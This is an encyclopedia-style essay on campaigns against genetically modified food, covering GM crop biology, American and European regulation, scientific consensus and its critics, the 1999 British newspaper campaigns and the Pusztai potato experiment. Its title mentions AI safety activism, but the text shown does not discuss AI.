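# Campaigns against genetically modified food: their success against scientific opinion, its costs, and the comparison with AI safety activism

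## Genetically modified crops, the rules before 1996 and what scientists agree on

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed by laboratory methods, usually by adding a gene from another organism. Farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. Within a few years, campaigners in Europe had forced food made from them off supermarket shelves and nearly stopped farmers there from growing the crops, although most scientists held that the approved products were as safe to eat as ordinary food. People still argue about what the campaigns achieved and what harm they did, and some now compare them with the campaigns to slow or regulate advanced artificial intelligence.

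Elsewhere the crops spread quickly. In 2015 they covered about 12 percent of the world's planted cropland, according to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the institution that advises the American government on science. GM varieties grew on 83 percent of the world's soybean land and 75 percent of its cotton land, but only 29 percent of its maize land. In 2019 GM crops covered 190 million hectares, 91 percent of it in the United States, Brazil, Argentina, Canada and India, according to *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues, 2023). Nearly all of these plants are engineered to kill certain insects, survive a weedkiller, or do both.

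### How the two main kinds of GM crop work

Maize MON 810 is a Bt crop, which means it makes an insect-killing protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company that Bayer has since bought, made it with a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells. A few cells take the new DNA into their chromosomes, and breeders grow whole plants from those cells. For MON 810, the DNA was a shortened version of the bacterial gene *cry1Ab*, according to a feeding study on fish, *Herbivorous Juvenile Grass Carp (Ctenopharyngodon idella) Fed with Genetically Modified MON 810*. When a European corn borer caterpillar eats the maize, the protein disrupts its gut cells and the caterpillar dies. Farmers in the European Union have grown MON 810 since 2003. An *Annual post‐market environmental monitoring (PMEM) report* records that Spain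 had 107,749 of the roughly 116,900 hectares grown there in 2015.

Someone using a gene gun cannot control where the new DNA lands. In MON 810 maize, it landed in the middle of what looks like a working maize gene. Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 810 for renewal authorisation*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's risk-assessment agency. They also found that some of the maize's own DNA may have been deleted or rearranged there. They judged it unlikely that the altered stretch could produce anything resembling a known toxin or allergen.

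The most widely planted herbicide-tolerant crop has been soybean, and the best-known variety is soybean 40-3-2, which Monsanto sold as Roundup Ready. Plants need an enzyme called EPSPS to make certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, kills plants by binding to that enzyme and blocking it. Glyphosate binds much less tightly to a soil bacterium's version of EPSPS, according to *Degradation of CP4-EPSPS with a Psychrophilic Bacterium Stenotrophomonas maltophilia 780*. A soybean with the bacterial gene keeps making amino acids after spraying, so a farmer can treat the whole field and kill only the weeds. The soybean also contains, by accident, a stray fragment of 72 DNA letters that has no function, according to EFSA's *Risk assessment of a new bioinformatics evaluation of the insertion sites*. The agency found the soybean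 as safe as its conventional counterpart.

### Comparative safety assessment

Regulators worried at first about accidents of this kind. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) speculated that genetic modification might activate dormant metabolic pathways in a plant and make it produce toxins, according to *Evaluation of the use of untargeted metabolomics in the safety assessment*. A year later the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed the standard of "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from normal consumption.

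The difficulty lay in how to test for it. Toxicologists usually test a pesticide by feeding animals doses thousands of times higher than people will meet, then setting a safe limit far below the dose that causes harm. Nobody can do that with maize. A rat can eat only so much of it, and a diet of little else will make the rat ill for reasons that have nothing to do with genes. Many ordinary foods would also fail a pesticide test, since they contain natural substances that are harmful in quantity. Regulators therefore settled on comparison. Codex Alimentarius' *Guideline for the Conduct of Food Safety Assessment* (2003), from the international food-standards body of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, asks how the new food differs from its closest conventional relative, and whether any difference matters to health. In outline, a developer has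 to:

1. Describe the crop, how people have eaten it in the past, and the organism that supplied the gene, with any toxins or allergens that either contains.
2. Describe how the new DNA went in and what became of it: how many copies there are, where they sit, what proteins they could produce, and whether the plant passes the trait on unchanged.
3. Test the new protein. This means comparing its sequence with those of known toxins and allergens, and checking whether heat and simulated digestion break it down. If it resembles nothing that people have eaten safely, animal tests may follow.
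4. Measure the make-up of the plant against that of its conventional counterpart. For a potato the list includes protein, starch, vitamin C and glycoalkaloids, which are the potato's own natural poisons.
5. Consider what processing does to the food, and whether any change in nutrients would affect people's diets.

Regulators call the comparison "substantial equivalence", a term that has caused much confusion. Codex describes the comparison as a starting point that shows assessors where to look, and says the result does not imply absolute safety.

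EU rules have since made the measuring step stricter. According to Kleter and colleagues, the developer grows the GM plant at eight or more sites, beside its counterpart and at least six ordinary commercial varieties, and runs two statistical tests on each component. The difference test starts from the assumption that the GM plant and its counterpart have the same average, and checks for evidence against it. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the GM plant differs from the commercial varieties by at least a set margin, and the developer needs enough data to reject it. A small or careless trial will seldom detect a difference, so the first test alone would make any plant look harmless, but such a trial would also fail to prove equivalence.

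Difference tests also produce false positives. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a trial that measures 60 components in two identical plants will find about three statistically significant differences by chance. Kleter and colleagues found that most of the differences seen in Europe fell within the normal range of commercial varieties, and they propose dropping the difference test.

The National Academies describe gaps in the method. No animal model can predict food allergy, so assessors rely on indirect signs. The digestion test assumes a strongly acidic gut, which a substantial share of people do not have. Rodent feeding studies use groups so small that they may miss a real effect. The company that wants to sell the seed also supplies the data on its composition.

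### The American and European rules

Before any of these crops reached the shops, the United States and Europe had already chosen different ways to regulate them. The American rules date from June 1986, when the White House published the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). A working group of federal agencies had concluded that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests could mostly cope with the new techniques, and Congress passed no new law. The FDA would handle food, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture the growing of plants. Under this approach, called product-based regulation, agencies assess what the finished product is and how people will use it. In stating this principle, the FDA rejected "a priori assumptions about certain processes".

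The working group also wanted to avoid holding back "an infant industry", and the White House announcement in the Reagan Library (1986) presented biotechnology as a future industrial force in which America led the world, so critics could fairly read the policy as commercial as well as scientific. The policy was also not purely product-based, because the Department of Agriculture required a permit for engineered organisms that contained DNA from a plant pest. For many crops, the method of making them therefore triggered a review.

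Europe wrote a new law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which covered any organism whose genetic material had been changed in a way that "does not occur naturally" through mating or the ordinary reshuffling of genes. This is process-based regulation, since the method alone brings a plant under the law. The directive exempted mutagenesis, the use of radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, on the ground that such older techniques had a long safety record. Its procedure therefore applied to a plant made herbicide-tolerant by inserting a gene but not to one given the same trait by mutagenesis.

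A developer first needed consent for field trials, which had to move "step by step" from tight containment to open fields. To sell the crop, the developer then applied to one national authority, which had 90 days to reject the application or forward it to the European Commission with a favourable opinion. Every other member state then had 60 days to object, with reasons. If the governments could not settle an objection, their representatives voted on a Commission proposal by weighted majority. If that failed, the matter went to ministers, and if they had not acted after three months, the Commission adopted its own proposal. An approved crop was legal throughout the Community, but under Article 16 a government with "justifiable reasons" to see a risk could ban it provisionally on its own territory. Governments could therefore resist a crop both during approval and afterwards, and several did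 both once the public turned against GM food in the late 1990s.

The two systems differed more in their laws than in how they assessed safety. *Feasibility of a safe innovation framework for crop breeding*, a 2025 review, found that food safety assessments are very similar across countries, even where the laws differ. Europe had added a separate legal category for GM organisms and a political vote on each disputed product.

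### The precautionary principle

European policy on GM crops came to be based on the precautionary principle, a phrase that people on both sides have used for quite different rules. Governments endorsed the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version permits a government to act early but doesn't specify how much it should do.

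The strong version shifts the burden of proof. *From disagreements to dialogue*, a study of the debate over vitamin-enriched Golden Rice, takes a form of it from the geographer Timothy O'Riordan, in which the people who propose a new product must show that it is harmless for as long as scientists have not reached a consensus. No food could meet this demand if it is read literally, because no set of tests can rule out every harm, and conventional varieties have never had to meet it. Its defenders can answer that drug companies have to prove their products safe, to a reasonable standard, before they sell them. The FDA's own 1986 policy put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

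The preamble to Directive 90/220 called for preventive action and warned that the effects of a release might be irreversible, though the directive never used the phrase "precautionary principle". Authorities could consent to a release only once they were satisfied that it would be safe, so in practice how strict the rule was depended on how much evidence they required.

### What scientists agree on

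Scientists agree most broadly about the safety of eating GM food. The National Academies gave the question to a committee of 20, which heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 comments and documents from the public. The animal feeding studies it reviewed were often poorly designed, but together they showed no harm. Livestock health records showed no decline after GM feed arrived. The committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. Cancer rates followed similar patterns in both regions, as did autism rates among American and British children. The committee also found no link between GM food and obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or food allergies.

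Comparisons between whole populations could expose a large effect on health but would miss a small or slow one. So the committee concluded only that it had found no differences that pointed to a higher risk from the GM foods then on sale than from their conventional counterparts. It added that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that even careful study fails to detect.

The most quoted sentence in the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* makes a different claim, that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than the products of conventional breeding. The sentence, which the Global Farmer Network's *Twenty Five Years of EU Biotechnology Research* reproduces, draws on a programme of more than 130 projects over 25 years. The Commission's report itself covers 50 projects from 2001 to 2010, which cost the EU €200 million according to the European Commission (2010).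 Because the claim is about the technique, a particular GM plant could still be dangerous, as could a conventionally bred one. This is why both Codex and the National Academies want each crop judged separately.

Most of the public has not shared the scientists' view. In a Pew Research Center survey (2015), 88 percent of the surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society, said GM food was generally safe to eat. Among the American public, 37 percent agreed and 57 percent called it generally unsafe. This was the widest gap between the two groups on any issue in the survey. Of the same scientists, 87 percent accepted a human role in global warming, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016).

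The campaign group GMO Free USA objected that Pew had not tested what the scientists in its poll knew about the subject (GMWatch, *GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey*, 2015). The objection is fair, since the society's members include physicists and engineers. The poll is good evidence of what scientists in general believe, but the expert reviews are better evidence of whether they are right. Pew asked the public again in 2016, and 39 percent said GM food was worse for health than other food. The Genetic Literacy Project, which favours the technology, presented this as a sharp improvement, but Pew had changed the question, so the two figures do not show a trend.

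Later reviews have not changed the scientific position. For EFSA's 2024 reassessment of MON 810, Bayer searched a decade of literature and found 1,784 publications, 80 of them relevant to food and feed safety. Mullins and colleagues judged the search acceptable and found nothing in the results that changed the original verdict. *Rethinking progress*, a 2025 review, finds that opponents lack substantial evidence of harm and adds that many public concerns rest on values.

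### The scientists who dissent

A minority of researchers reject the word "consensus". In 2012 the AAAS board declared that food from GM crops was "no riskier" than the same food from conventionally bred plants. The European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility, a group critical of the technology, replied in 2013 that it strongly rejected the claim of a consensus, according to *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety*. Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues published the reply in *Environmental Sciences Europe* in 2015 as "No scientific consensus on GMO safety", with more than 300 signatures. They argued that the evidence was too thin and contradictory to show whether GM food was safe or dangerous, that industry had paid for much of it, and that companies could use their patents and contracts to deny independent researchers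 access to the seeds.

Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy at Tufts University, went further the same year in "An Illusory Consensus behind GMO Health Assessment". He counted 26 animal-feeding studies that reported harm or unresolved doubts, which on this view are enough to keep the question open. He also complained that scientists who published such results faced attacks on their reputations.

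The reply is that the quality of the papers matters as well as their number. Alexander Panchin and Alexander Tuzhikov reanalysed several of the most cited studies of this kind and found that they compared many measurements without correcting for the number of comparisons. After that correction, the apparent harms were no more than chance would produce. This is the same problem as with the 60 plant components, but in rats. The two best-known rat experiments also led to long disputes of their own.

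Concerns about funding are harder to dismiss. HealthyWomen's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* reports that Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, accused the National Academies of taking funds from biotechnology firms and choosing "pro-GMO scientists". Foundations, the Department of Agriculture and the Academies funded the 2016 review itself. But much of the evidence available to any such review comes from industry, and the committee asked for public money to pay for independent follow-up studies when early ones give unclear results.

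Part of the disagreement is about how broad the safety claim should be. *Could global norms enable definition of sustainable farming systems* quotes a UN committee report saying that the WHO found no confirmed health hazard in the GM foods on the market, but warned against extrapolating too far from that. The dissenters are right to object to the slogan that all GM food is safe, and the National Academies committee avoided sweeping statements for the same reason. The dissenters also dispute the narrower claim that approved GM foods are as safe as their conventional counterparts, but no harm they have reported has stood up to checking.

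### Weeds, wildlife, seeds and farms

The National Academies' findings on questions other than food safety are mixed, because the effects depend on the crop, the trait and the place. Bt maize and cotton reduced insecticide spraying, and Bt fields tended to have more kinds of insects than conventional fields sprayed with insecticide. Pests were slow to become resistant in the United States, where regulators required farmers to plant some non-Bt crop nearby as a refuge for susceptible insects. In India, resistance is widespread in the pink bollworm, a cotton pest.

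Herbicide-tolerant crops have a worse record. In many places farmers sprayed glyphosate year after year, and weeds evolved to survive it. Glyphosate also kills milkweed, which monarch caterpillars eat. Researchers disagreed on whether this had contributed to the butterfly's decline, and studies up to March 2016 had not settled the question. The safety of glyphosate itself is also disputed. The WHO's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and EFSA then concluded that it was unlikely to be. A person can accept that Roundup Ready soybeans are safe to eat and still object to the way farmers grow them.

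Both sides have overstated their case on yields. Experiments indicate that the two traits protect harvests from insects and weeds, yet American yields of maize, cotton and soybean rose no faster after the switch to GM seed than before it. Most farmers who adopted the crops gained financially, though results varied widely. GM seed costs more, and while the extra cost is usually a small part of a farm's total spending, a poor farmer without credit sometimes can't afford it. The supply of non-GM seed shrank in the United States and Brazil. The committee could not tell whether the concentration of the seed trade in a few companies had raised prices, and asked for more research. It found that patents on both GM and conventionally bred crops let well-funded institutions keep small farmers and plant breeders from using a variety.

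## Frankenstein food and the Pusztai potato experiment, 1996 to 1999

British consumers received the first GM foods fairly well, according to *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament's science office. In the early 1990s shops began to sell "vegetarian" cheese, made with an enzyme from GM yeast instead of one from calves' stomachs, and in 1995 and 1996 two supermarket chains introduced a GM tomato paste. Some campaign groups objected, but Durant and Lindsey found no sustained criticism of either product in the press. They described public opinion as cautiously approving in 1996 and sceptically disapproving by late 1999.

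### Mad cow disease, soya and a cloned sheep

Durant and Lindsey trace the change to two events in 1996. In March the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that people had most probably caught it from beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe. People who had believed them now had a reason to doubt official advice about other food, even though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification.

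In the autumn, shipments of American soya and maize began to arrive with GM and conventional crops mixed together. Until then, people who disliked the idea of GM food could simply not buy the tomato paste. But soya was an ingredient in a great many processed foods, and European rules on labelling GM ingredients took effect only in September 1998, so most people would soon be eating GM food without knowing it. Shoppers could resent this even if they accepted every finding about safety. The imports also gave the critics a common cause. Over the next two years Friends of the Earth, the Consumers' Association and the Soil Association, which represents organic farmers, formed a loose and increasingly powerful lobby.

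Dolly the sheep is a less certain influence. In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned her from an adult cell, a first for a mammal. Dolly made genetics front-page news, and the idea of scientists manufacturing life suited the Frankenstein image. But she was not a crop or a food, and Durant and Lindsey do not count her among the events that turned people against GM food.

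By the end of 1998 the opposition had some respectable members. The Prince of Wales had called for a public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops in Britain. English Nature, the government's adviser on wildlife, had asked for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting. The House of Commons had banned GM food from its own restaurants.

### Where "Frankenfood" came from

The word "Frankenfood" is American. In June 1992 the *New York Times* published a letter from Paul Lewis, a professor of English at Boston College, about the FDA's decision to exempt GM crops from case-by-case review. Lewis agreed with Sheldon Krimsky, who had criticised the decision in the same newspaper and who much later disputed the scientific consensus. If scientists wanted to sell people "Frankenfood", Lewis wrote, perhaps it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". Barrett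 (1999) reproduced the letter in *new term?*, a message to a mailing list on American dialect. Shapiro (1999), a librarian at Yale, reported on the same list that a search of the Nexis newspaper archive made it clear that Lewis had coined the word in that letter.

People had linked Frankenstein to food before that. Word Histories' *‘Frankenstein food’* (2022) gives an example from 1973, when the president of a British naturopaths' association warned a conference that factory-made food might cause disorders that would make Frankenstein "pale into insignificance". American dieters in the 1970s used "Frankenstein food" for whatever they could not stop eating. People could therefore already apply the image to any food that seemed artificial. It suited genetically modified food better than most, since Mary Shelley's novel is about a scientist who makes a living thing and loses control of it. The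 phrase draws attention to the maker's recklessness but leaves out what the scientist changed in the plant and how the result was tested.

The phrase had reached Britain by September 1994, when the *Guardian* used it to announce an article on genetic engineering. That December the *Evening Standard* reported that the seed company Zeneca wanted to sell products made from GM tomatoes, which it said people had "dubbed" Frankenstein food. The Co-op, a supermarket chain, had already refused to stock them because it said they were no better than the normal versions. Shoppers accepted the tomato paste anyway, so a frightening name was evidently not enough to put them off in 1995, before the BSE announcement and the unlabelled soya.

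### The newspaper campaigns of February 1999

The House of Lords science committee commissioned Durant and Lindsey's study because many scientists thought the press had behaved disgracefully. Durant, Lindsey and their colleagues collected every article on genetics or biotechnology in 11 national newspapers from 8 January to 8 June 1999, except routine reports of DNA tests in criminal cases. Of the 1,854 articles, 1,150 were about GM food itself and another 372 mentioned it in passing. Coders recorded the type of article, the writer's specialism, and any mention of BSE or organic farming. The coding was 94 percent reliable in a check of 5 percent of the sample.

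Coverage grew quickly in early February. The Conservative opposition broke with years of agreement between the parties and called for a moratorium, which the prime minister, Tony Blair, refused. On 6 February the *Daily Mail* launched a campaign to alert the public to "Frankenstein" foods, and the *Independent on Sunday* began its own the next day, demanding a three-year freeze. On 12 February the *Guardian* published a statement, organised by Friends of the Earth, in which 22 scientists supported Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist in Aberdeen who had lost his job after saying on television that GM potatoes had harmed his rats. GM food led the news for more than a week. After Blair said that he ate GM food himself, the *Mirror* ran the front-page headline "The Prime Monster", and Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside 10 Downing Street.

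Some of the reporting was wrong. On 16 February the *Guardian* announced that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, controlled the patent on a key piece of DNA in Pusztai's potatoes. Monsanto owned the patent, and the editor apologised the next day. The *Express* printed "Mutant crops could kill you" on its front page. That week the agriculture minister Jeff Rooker told the Commons that the only GM foods on sale were a tomato paste, soya and maize, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of debates.

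Durant and Lindsey found that coverage differed more between newspapers that campaigned against GM food and those that did not than between tabloids and broadsheets. Scientists tended to blame the tabloids, but the eight of 11 papers that campaigned, openly or in their general tone, also included the *Guardian*, the *Observer* and both *Independent* titles. *The Times*, the *Sunday Times* and the *Daily Telegraph* kept to ordinary reporting, though the *Telegraph* too used "Frankenstein foods" in headlines, inside quotation marks. In the campaigning papers, 27 percent of the articles were comment on GM food and 25 percent were news, compared with 22 and 33 percent in the other three. A chi-square test, which measures how far two patterns depart from what would be expected if they were the same, gave a value of 67 for campaigning papers against the rest and 34 for broadsheets against tabloids.

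This comparison is partly circular. The researchers classed some papers as campaigning because of their emotive language or the amount of comment they printed, so these papers were likely to show more comment. The timing is better evidence. Before February, about a third of the campaigning papers' articles on the subject were comment, and the other papers had published none. The campaigning papers also raised most of the new issues first, so they seem to have set the agenda for the rest of the press.

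The counts also show why scientists felt ignored. Political reporters wrote about a third of the news stories, and science and technology reporters wrote about a tenth. Editors were treating GM food as a question of politics, the environment and consumer rights, and the scientists in the coverage often appeared as participants in a political fight. In January, 25 percent of the articles mentioned BSE, but only 13 percent did over the whole period, as arguments specific to GM food took over. No article used the abbreviation "GM" on its own at the start of January, but almost half did by the end of May.

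A BBC radio interview on 12 February shows how BSE affected the debate over GM food. The BBC's science correspondent explained advocates' argument that GM food was unlike BSE because scientists already knew a lot about what food contains. The presenter, John Humphrys, answered, "Well, they told us that about BSE". No feeding study could have answered that objection, because it was about whether to believe the people reporting the study.

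### Whether the newspapers changed people's minds

A count of articles doesn't measure their effect on readers. Durant and Lindsey describe a loop in which the press and public opinion strengthened each other, rather than claiming that the press drove opinion or merely followed it. Editors would probably not have campaigned unless they expected readers to agree. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express* were fighting for circulation and competed to be the more indignant. The *Sunday Times* had once campaigned alone, without success, against the accepted scientific view of AIDS, which suggests that a newspaper can't create a cause from nothing. On this account the *Guardian* statement was a trigger, but public opinion was already so far from government policy that another event might have had the same effect.

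Researchers need to survey people before and after the coverage to separate its effect from existing attitudes. *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) used attitude data from before, during and after the increase in reporting to test the theory of the "social amplification of risk", which holds that the attention people and institutions pay to a hazard can make it seem larger or smaller. The paper concluded that the data supported the theory. This is better evidence of influence than any count of headlines, but the coverage coincided with a party-political row, supermarket announcements and street protests, so it's hard to say how much of the effect came from the newspapers alone.

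*Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests that this influence had limits. It examined British press and television reporting of risks in the same half-year, and also studied how ordinary people interpreted them. It rejected the idea that people passively absorb what experts tell them, finding instead that they combined media reports with personal experience and what they already knew. A wider review, *Mass media framing of biotechnology* (Marks et al., 2007), observed that public attitudes seemed to mirror the press, which was more favourable to medical than to agricultural biotechnology, but this could be because the press either led public attitudes or followed them.

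The campaigns probably sped up a change that had begun in 1996 and gave people words to describe it. They also made it much harder for politicians to ignore. At the start of February, a MORI poll had already found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety.

### The potatoes and the rats

Pusztai's research began as an attempt to improve safety testing. In 1995 the Scottish agriculture department funded a three-year project to find genes that would protect crops against insects and nematode worms without harming other animals or people. Pusztai, who worked at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, coordinated it. He was an authority on lectins, sugar-binding proteins that many plants make to defend against pests. Some are also poisonous to mammals, such as the lectin in raw kidney beans, which damages the gut.

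Pusztai chose a lectin from snowdrops because it looked harmless. In six years of earlier work, his group had fed it to young rats in larger amounts than any GM plant would be likely to make, with no apparent ill effect. Other scientists had put the gene for the lectin into potatoes. Nobody intended to sell these potatoes, and no company had applied for permission to do so. The Rowett team was to use them as a model for developing better tests.

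According to the scientists' own accounts and Goddard, a journalist who covered the affair in 1999, the experiment mainly compared rats fed GM potatoes, rats fed potatoes of the unmodified parent variety, and rats fed parent potatoes mixed with snowdrop lectin. If only the rats fed GM potatoes became unhealthy, the lectin could not be the cause, and suspicion would fall on something else about the GM potato, perhaps the process of inserting the gene. The team used both raw and cooked potatoes, and fed some rats a diet based on milk protein. It ran three ten-day trials and one 110-day trial, with about 170 rats in all. The researchers dissected and weighed some 20 tissues from each rat, and tested how vigorously its lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, multiplied when stimulated.

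Unexpectedly, one of the team's two GM potato lines had about 20 percent less protein than the parent variety, and starch and sugar levels also differed. In the ten-day trials, rats fed GM potatoes had weaker lymphocyte responses than rats fed ordinary ones, and some of their organs differed in weight. Rats on the lectin-spiked diet did not show the same changes. In his evidence to a Commons committee, *Memorandum submitted by Dr Arpad Janos Pusztai* (1999), Pusztai concluded that GM potatoes with the snowdrop gene had significant effects on organ development, metabolism and immunity.

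The results of the 110-day trial were less clear. Lymphocytes from rats fed GM potatoes responded as poorly as those from rats fed ordinary potatoes. Pusztai thought natural potato toxins might have built up and suppressed the response in both groups.

### The television interview and the suspension

In late June 1998 Pusztai recorded an interview for *World in Action*, a current-affairs programme on the commercial channel ITV. The Rowett had agreed to the interview, and its press officer attended. Pusztai spoke for 150 seconds in the programme, which went out on 10 August. He gave no experimental details, but said he had found slight stunting of growth and an effect on the rats' immune systems. He said that he would not eat GM food himself given the choice, and that it was "very, very unfair" to use fellow citizens as guinea pigs. He also said he believed the technology could be made to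 work.

MPs later asked Pusztai what evidence he had for the remark about guinea pigs. He answered that scientists had published only one peer-reviewed feeding study of a GM food, a 1996 paper on herbicide-tolerant soybeans. His complaint about how little had been published was reasonable, but a viewer who had just heard about ailing rats would have taken the remark as a report of danger.

The Rowett at first praised his work, but its press release of 10 August described potatoes with a gene for concanavalin A, a lectin from jack beans that is toxic to mammals. The team had never fed such potatoes to rats. Pusztai said nobody had shown him the release. The institute's director, Philip James, said Pusztai had rewritten a section of the draft but had not seen the final version. When the mistake came out, the Rowett spread the claim that Pusztai had muddled his results. On 12 August James suspended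 him, took away his data and forbade him to speak publicly about the work. James later said he had only insisted that Pusztai keep to published research when speaking to the media.

A four-man committee audited the work in August. It decided that Pusztai's data did not support his conclusions. Pusztai complained that the audit took less than ten hours and that only one member had experience with animals. He received some of the data in October and had until 22 October to reply. The Rowett published the audit without his reply. He then sent the audit and his reply to about 30 scientists who had asked for them, and some of them signed the statement that appeared in the *Guardian* in February. By then the institute had let his contract lapse.

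The two sides disagreed less about GM safety testing in general than the headlines implied. James and his colleague Andrew Chesson told the same Commons committee that the American tests were not rigorous enough for upcoming GM crops. For instance, companies often tested a protein made by bacteria instead of the plant's version, although the two might behave differently. James and Chesson proposed more sensitive methods for finding unintended changes, but said they had no concerns about the few GM foods then on sale in Britain.

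### What was wrong with the experiment

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sent the available papers to six anonymous reviewers with expertise in statistics, nutrition, immunology and related fields. All six found the work flawed. The Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) advised against drawing any conclusions from it. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises the government, had reached a similar view in May in its *Statement on Studies of Potatoes Genetically Modified to Produce Galanthus nivalis Lectin* (*Galanthus nivalis* is the snowdrop).

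The most serious problem was that the groups of rats ate different diets. Young rats grow more slowly on less protein, whatever the source of their food, and underfeeding changes the weight of an animal's organs. The GM potatoes had less protein, so the team added protein to the diet in the long trial, partly to satisfy official rules against starving laboratory animals. This made up for the missing protein, but the two groups were then eating different supplements. The potatoes also differed in starch, and the Committee on Toxicity pointed out that raw potato starch is bad for rats in any case. With so many differences between the diets, no one could tell which had affected the rats.

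Each diet group had only six rats, so one or two unusual animals could shift the average enough to produce a false effect or hide a real one. Stanley Ewen, the Aberdeen pathologist who examined the rats' intestines, told MPs that the results were "an initial step" because the groups were so small, and he recommended further experiments.

The researchers also made a very large number of comparisons. Pusztai addressed this by telling MPs that chance alone should have produced about six statistically significant differences, whereas his team had found 50. At the usual 5 percent threshold, six false positives would correspond to about 120 comparisons, so 50 is far more than expected. It suggests that the groups of rats really did differ, but not that genetic modification was the reason, because their diets differed in other ways. The 50 results were not separate pieces of evidence, because, as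 the Royal Society noted, underfeeding affects many organs at once. A single cause could therefore produce several differences in the same animals.

The results were also inconsistent. Graham Horgan, the statistician whose independent analysis Pusztai submitted to the Commons committee, found "no consistent pattern" in the organ weights over the four experiments. Pusztai replied that the experiments had used two different lines of potato and different amounts of protein, so nobody should expect their results to match. If so, the experiments could not confirm one another. On immunity, the Royal Society's reviewers found that the team had used the wrong statistical tests, and that the right comparisons left no interpretable differences. As far as the reviewers could tell, the people taking the measurements had also known which diet each rat had eaten, which makes unconscious bias possible.

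Finally, the experiment couldn't test its boldest claim, that the process of genetic modification was itself to blame, because it lacked control potatoes that had gone through the same laboratory procedure without receiving the lectin gene. Scientists regrow a modified potato plant from cells or scraps of tissue, and regrowth alone can alter the plant. Pusztai's memorandum lists this as a possible explanation for the odd composition of his potatoes. The Royal Society's reviewers wanted trials with several separately made GM lines, which would have shown whether the effect came from genetic modification in general or from one unusual plant.

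Pusztai objected that the Society had reviewed internal reports that he had never meant to publish and that left out much of the experimental design. The Society answered that the reports were already public and that he had mentioned further information without supplying it. His objection about missing details is partly fair, but it doesn't make his conclusions sound, because he himself reported that the diets differed in protein.

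Even a flawless experiment would have provided little evidence about the food in the shops, because it concerned one gene in an experimental potato that nobody was selling. Comparative safety assessment would also have flagged that potato for its low protein before anyone ate it. Pusztai himself regarded the potatoes as not "substantially equivalent" to their parent.

### The *Lancet* paper

In October 1999 the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin* (Ewen and Pusztai, 1999), a short paper on the rats' intestines. It covered one ten-day trial with six rats on each diet and made no claims about growth or immunity. Rats that ate GM potatoes had thicker stomach linings, which Ewen and Pusztai attributed mainly to the lectin. Rats fed raw GM potatoes also had deeper crypts (the small pits between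 the projections that line the gut) in part of the small intestine. Rats fed potatoes spiked with lectin did not, so Ewen and Pusztai suggested that another part of the inserted DNA, or the process of modification, might be responsible.

In a commentary in the same issue, Harry Kuiper and colleagues at a Dutch state institute for food quality wrote that the experiments were incomplete, used too few animals and lacked controls, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*. The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, objects that the researchers ruled out the lectin and then blamed an unknown effect of genetic modification without looking for other causes.

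Supporters of Pusztai often point out that five of the *Lancet*'s six reviewers backed publication of the paper, but not all of them did so out of confidence in its results. Four found it acceptable after revision. The fifth found flaws but favoured publication anyway, because a rejection might look like a plot against Pusztai and because other scientists ought to be able to judge the data. The sixth, John Pickett of the Institute of Arable Crops Research, opposed publication and said so in public. Times Higher Education reported at the time that two reviewers had opposed publication and that the other four had approved it to avoid accusations of a cover-up.

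The *Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, had already attacked the Royal Society. An editorial in the journal said that Pusztai had been unwise to announce results on television, but called the Society's decision to review unpublished work "breathtaking impertinence". Horton later said that he had received an aggressive phone call warning him that publishing the paper could affect his position. Peter Lachmann, president of the Academy of Medical Sciences and a former officer of the Royal Society, confirmed that he had called, but denied making any threat. He thought the journal should have returned the paper and asked for more data. *'Scaremongering' Lancet accused of causing harm to health and wasting millions*, a news report reposted by the campaign group GMWatch, says that 30 fellows of the Society later accused the *Lancet* of publishing scare stories, and gave GM crops as one example.

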